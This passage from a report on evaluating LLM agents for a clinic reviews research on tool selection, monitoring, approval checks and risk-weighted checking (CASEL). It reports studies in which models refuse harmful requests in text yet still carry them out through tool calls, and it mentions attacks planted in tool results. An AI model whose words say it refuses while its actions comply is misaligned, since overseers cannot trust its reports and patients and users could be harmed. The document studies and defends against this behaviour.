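Few studies show whether improving one component improves the whole agent. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (Zhang and Chang, 2026) reviewed 348 studies that replaced one decision-making part of an agent, such as the part that picks tools. Of these, 222 reported a score for the component's own decisions. Among those 222, 142 also reported a measured task result, 49 reported only a proxy for it, and 31 reported neither.

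Even the 142 papers may not answer the question, since a paper can report a component score for one replacement and a task result for another. Zhang and Chang therefore examined 94 comparisons from 42 studies more closely. Only 33 measured the outcome of whole tasks, and only nine of those are documented as keeping the response to the component's decisions the same, which is necessary to credit a gain to better decisions.

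In two of the nine comparisons, the component score and the task result moved in opposite directions. One set-up of the SchemaRouter system picked data fields more accurately (an F1 score of 0.75 against 0.59) but gave fewer correct answers (0.56 against 0.71), even though it selected the same tools. Zhang and Chang chose the comparisons deliberately, some of them to check claims in their own drafts, so two of nine is not an estimate of how often this happens.

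The evidence is uneven across the four kinds of decision that matter most to the clinic:

| Decision | Studies in the review | Comparisons examined | Comparisons of whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting tools or skills | 84 | 37 | 11 |
| Routing steps to different models | 56 | 4 | 2 |
| Monitoring a run and intervening | 49 | 13 | 9 |
| Approving actions before they run | 41 | 6 | 4 |

A score can look better because it leaves out the hard cases. With an adaptive shortlist called BoR, the agent chose the right tool 93.1% of the time when that tool was on the list, compared with 87.1% for a fixed list of five. But over all requests, its accuracy was 71.7%, lower than the fixed list's 73.3%. These figures imply that the right tool was on the adaptive list for about 77% of requests and on the fixed list for about 84%.

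**Routing.** Most routing studies ran live agents, but the review examined only four comparisons, too few to show whether better routing decisions improve results. One system, AgentRouter, tested its fallback using the true quality of each answer, which would not be available in real use.

In Outcome Monitors, a monitor warned the agent when it detected a problem and listed ways to recover. Adding it raised the share of completed workflows from 10.9% to 28.1%. Moving the warnings to other moments made almost no difference (32 of 114 workflows completed, compared with 33), but removing the recovery information lowered completions from 43 to 30. A team might therefore have gained nothing by continuing to improve the timing of the warnings. Outcome Monitors did not test whether it matters which workflows receive a warning.

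A monitor can also do damage by interrupting runs that were going well. Zhang and Chang write the net change in task success as

$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

where $p$ is the share of runs that would fail without the monitor, $r$ is the share of those that it rescues, and $d$ is the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. Suppose 10% of the clinic's runs would fail, and a monitor rescues half of them but ruins 6% of the rest. Then $\Delta = 0.05 - 0.054 = -0.004$, so slightly fewer runs succeed. The monitor could still be well worth having. If each failure were a double dose with a severity weight of 100 and each ruined run a delay with a weight of 10, it would prevent a loss of 5 per run and cause a loss of 0.54.

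**Approval.** Four of the six comparisons measured whole tasks. A separate simulation in the review suggests that an approval score could miss a large drop in task success. The simulated system kept 99.5% of errors contained whether or not it could return to an earlier state, but without that ability its task success fell from 83.3% to 2.6%. After an approval check stops something, the system needs a way to continue, such as a pharmacist who answers quickly.

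The evidence on harm is thinner still. The review is about task success, and it left out studies concerned solely with preventing attacks.

### Safe text and unsafe tool calls

Studies of tool use measure something closer to harm, and they show that text scores can be a poor guide to actions. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) scored written answers from four commercial models on eight qualities, including safety, fairness and transparency, and failed any answer with an overall score below 7 out of 10. They also gave each model 400 scenarios with tools, such as bank transfers and changes to file permissions, and measured how often it made an unsafe call.

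| Model | Failed written answers | Unsafe tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.3 | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.4% | 9.6% |

GPT-5.3 did better than GPT-5.2 on text but made unsafe tool calls about twice as often, so a team that upgraded because of the text scores would have roughly doubled its rate of unsafe calls. Verma and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.3 is more likely to use tools in general because OpenAI designed it for coding agents.

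GPT-5.2's text score leaves out two of the six subjects, code and customer support, because the model returned too few usable answers. This omission doesn't explain the reversal, because the gap is even wider on the four subjects that both models answered, where average failure rates were about 15.4% for GPT-5.2 and 5.4% for GPT-5.3. A better objection is that the text score mostly measures things other than safety. Only 0.9% of all answers failed on the safety part, while 93.0% failed on transparency.

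The study also tested two safeguards, and which worked better depended on the model. Checking the model's text before allowing a tool call cut Claude's unsafe calls from 8.0% to 2.4%, because Claude tended not to call tools when it refused in text. The same check lowered GPT-5.3's rate only to 14.0%. Checking the proposed call itself worked better for GPT-5.2 (5.2%) than for Claude (6.8%). Verma and colleagues make the product they tested, so a team should repeat the comparison on its own system.

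In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared text and actions more directly by giving five open-weight models the same harmful requests with and without tools. They used fixed rules to check the arguments of every tool call for problems such as missing authorisation. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe call when tools were available.

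Command R had the lowest rate of unsafe calls partly because it rarely called tools, rather than because it was especially careful. It called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called tools for just 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B.

A model that refuses a request in words may still carry it out. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found 219 cases across six models in which a model declined a harmful request in its text while carrying it out through a tool, even when the prompt stressed safety. Verma and colleagues found only one such case in 1,600 runs, perhaps because their models were newer or their scenarios more clear-cut. But about a tenth of their models' tool calls in unsafe scenarios still went ahead, without any refusal. In both studies, counting refusals would miss the unsafe calls.

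### Tool lists, tool searches and early actions

Some components that affect safety have no score. The format of the tool list is one, as the earlier comparison of a chatbot with an agent showed. *Tool Specifications Matter* also replaced the words in the list with nonsense while keeping its code-like structure. This barely restored the model's internal separation of harmful from harmless requests, which suggests that the structure causes most of the loss of separation.

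The study's remedy, SafeKeep, shows the model a plain-text version of the list while it judges whether a request is safe, then restores the original list to carry out the task. Across four models, the average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 23.8% to 70.6%. The success rate of attacks planted in tool results fell from 25.6% to 2.5%, and the agents could still handle ordinary tasks.

When agents have to search thousands of tools for the right ones, ordinary retrieval scores do predict task results. *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 7,615 requests and 43,215 tools, on which the best embedding model reached an nDCG@10 of only 0.34. On one set of tasks, GPT-3.5 completed 62.0% with hand-picked tools but 50.6% with tools that an embedding model found. Training the retrievers on examples of tool searches improved both their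 rankings and the share of tasks completed. If the clinic only wanted to complete more tasks, it could use nDCG to choose its tool search.

A relevant tool can still be the wrong one to use at a given step. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) tested four models on 102 calendar, email and file tasks with a library of 100 tools, and varied which tools the models could see at each step. It counted an action as premature if the agent sent, updated, shared or deleted something before doing so was appropriate.

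| Tools visible at each step | Tasks completed | Wrong tools per task | Premature actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 83% | 1.25 | 0.03 |
| Ten that best match the request's keywords | 72% | 1.93 | 0.06 |
| Five that best match | 61% | 2.36 | 0.03 |
| Only the next one needed | 99% | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Agents did worse with the keyword shortlists than when they were shown every tool. The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the filter had access to what each tool required and produced, and it left the model almost no choice. The tasks were also synthetic. Premature actions were rare throughout, and the study didn't measure their severity. Its count of wrong tools treats an unnecessary search the same as deleting the wrong file.

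The clinic could still apply the idea by hiding the tool that submits medication orders until the assistant has read the patient's record and the dosing guidance. The tool is relevant as soon as a doctor asks for an order, but using it before the assistant has read both is premature. Hiding it would prevent some of the worst errors without any new score.

After choosing the right tool, the agent must still fill in its arguments. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on how agents fail. One of them found that when a request lacks a necessary detail, models tend to invent a plausible value instead of asking. If the doctor forgets to give the patient's weight, an invented weight of 70 kg would pass any format check but could still produce a dangerous dose. The clinic should therefore include incomplete requests in its test and count invented values separately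 from other wrong arguments.

### CASEL: more checking for riskier actions

Severity weights can also guide an agent while it works. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, propose a program that sits between an agent and its tools and decides how carefully to check each call. For every proposed call, it estimates the probability $p$ that the call is wrong and the consequence $c$ if it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then picks the check $m$ with the lowest total cost:

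$$J(m) = \gamma_m\,p\,c + \text{cost}(m).$$

Here $\gamma_m$ is the share of errors that would remain after the check, and the last term covers computing and human time. Which checks are possible depends on whether the action is reversible. An agent can test a reversible change in a sandbox, a separate copy of the system, but an irreversible one may need a person's approval.

Suppose the clinic's assistant could also save draft orders. In the table, each call has a 20% chance of being wrong. As in the authors' simulation, verifying a call leaves 42% of errors, a sandbox leaves 15% and human approval leaves 4%. The checks have invented penalties of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, respectively.

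| Call | Consequence | No check | Verify | Sandbox | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the guidance | 0.05 | **0.010** | 0.024 | – | – |
| Save a draft order | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.054 | **0.042** | – |
| Submit an order | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.096 | – | **0.057** |

The search runs without a check, the draft goes to a sandbox, and the order goes to a pharmacist. A system based only on the chance of error would treat all three the same way.

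Zhang and colleagues tested CASEL in a simulation where each task had 20 actions. They counted a task as harmful if at least one serious action went wrong. The four methods in the table used the same amount of computing.

| How the system chose checks | Harmful tasks | Tasks without any error | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| By chance of error | 14.8% | 48.8% | 6.9% |
| By chance of error × consequence | 5.8% | 46.3% | 12.6% |
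| CASEL | 7.0% | 47.0% | 8.7% |
| CASEL, limited to verifying | 15.5% | 46.6% | 0% |

Taking consequences into account roughly halved the share of harmful tasks. CASEL's formula did not reduce harm more than simply multiplying the two estimates, but it needed about 30% fewer human approvals. Most of the benefit disappeared when CASEL could only verify calls, so matching the check to the action matters as much as finding the risky actions. The share of tasks without errors fell slightly because the system spent less effort on common but minor mistakes, so a team that judged it by task success alone would have rejected it.

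The simulation can't show how well CASEL would work in a clinic. It uses assumed values for how effective each check is, and a tired pharmacist may miss far more than 4% of wrong orders. The results also depend on good estimates. The share of harmful tasks rose from 7.0% to 18.8% when CASEL underestimated every consequence by half, and to 21.0% when every check was half as effective as assumed.

### The case for ordinary scores

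A sceptic could accept all this evidence and still prefer ordinary scores because weighted scores take more work. Recomputing recall takes only minutes, but if a clinician needs two minutes to label a query, labelling 1,000 queries takes about 33 hours, and the clinic may have to label more after each change.

Experts also disagree about the weights. When a choice depends on which expert is right, a weighted score can make a judgement look like a measurement.

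Weighted scores may also be easier to game. Developers who know that kidney questions carry most of the weight can tune the search for those questions and neglect the rest. They can also improve the score by labelling a severe error as moderate. The clinic can guard against this by having people outside the development team assign the labels, keeping some test cases secret and reporting the ordinary score beside the weighted one.

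These objections are strongest where errors do little harm and a later step catches them. If a query rewriter makes a spelling mistake and the search still finds the right passage, a clinician doesn't need to rate the mistake's severity. Weighting by consequence matters most for the few components that can cause an irreversible error that nobody notices in time.

A team needs component scores even if it measures the harm at the end. The final measurement is indispensable, but as the two clinical systems showed, it doesn't reveal what to fix. *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering*, by engineers at the software company Tessl, makes this argument about coding agents. It cites results in which one model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored anywhere from 58.0% to 79.8% on a benchmark of terminal tasks, depending on the surrounding software, which includes the prompt,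 the tools and the rules for retrying.

### A release scorecard

Before releasing a new version, the clinic can put the outcomes and the component scores on one page. The results and limits here are invented.

| Measure | Result | Limit | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses submitted, ordinary requests | 0 in 3,000 simulated runs | True rate below 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Harmful requests that the assistant helped with | 6 of 300 | True rate below 5% | Yes |
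| Expected loss from missing passages, per 1,000 queries | 240 | 278, as in the current version | Yes |
| Planted wrong doses stopped by the approval check | 184 of 200 (92%) | At least 95% | No |
| Correct orders held by the approval check | 31 of 1,000 | At most 50 | Yes |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 88% | At least 85% | Yes |
| Recall and faithfulness | Same as the current version | No unexplained fall | Yes |
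| Test of whether the scores predict harm | Done with the previous language model | Done with this version | No |

The first two limits apply to the highest rate consistent with the data, which is almost 1 in 1,000 for wrong doses and about 4% for harmful requests.

Each limit should be applied separately, because an average would let good recall make up for a weak approval check. The clinic should not release this version yet, even though no wrong dose got through in 3,000 runs. That result depends on the other components making few errors, and the approval check may be the only protection left if one of them gets worse. The rows for completed tasks and wrongly held orders prevent an assistant that does almost nothing from passing.

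The clinic also needs to record what it compared, so that people can tell later whether a result still applies. Zhang and Chang recommend naming the old and new components, stating what stayed the same, repeating the runs, reporting the uncertainty and counting all the costs, including retries. The Tessl engineers also recommend recording the versions of the model, the surrounding software, the test environment and the dataset.

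### When to repeat the prediction test

A score that predicted harm in one version of a system may not do so in the next. The clinic should repeat the test after any of these changes:

| Change | Why the earlier result may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| A new language model | GPT-5.3 had better text scores than GPT-5.2 but made more unsafe tool calls |
| New tools, or a new format for the tool list | The format alone can weaken refusals |
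| A new prompt, retry rule or limit on searches | The software around a model can change its results by 20 points |
| A new retriever, reranker or packing method | A stopping rule or prompt tuned to the old results may work badly with the new ones |
| New or revised documents | A missing passage matters more when no other document repeats it |
| More freedom to act, or a weaker approval check | Errors that someone used to catch can now reach a patient |
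| New kinds of users or requests | Better search helps a well-meaning user but may also help a poisoner |
| A new judge model or definition of harm | The measured harm can change while the system stays the same |

Small changes don't always require repeating the full test. The clinic can keep a fixed set of risky cases, such as kidney patients, incomplete requests and planted wrong doses, and run it after every change. If the scores and the harm still correlate, the clinic can wait for the next scheduled test. If they don't, it may be able to recalibrate with a modest number of new labels. Zhang and colleagues cite RAGScope, a system that decides whether to accept a retrieval-based answer or send it for review. It worked poorly on new sources but recovered with 100 to 200 labelled examples from them.
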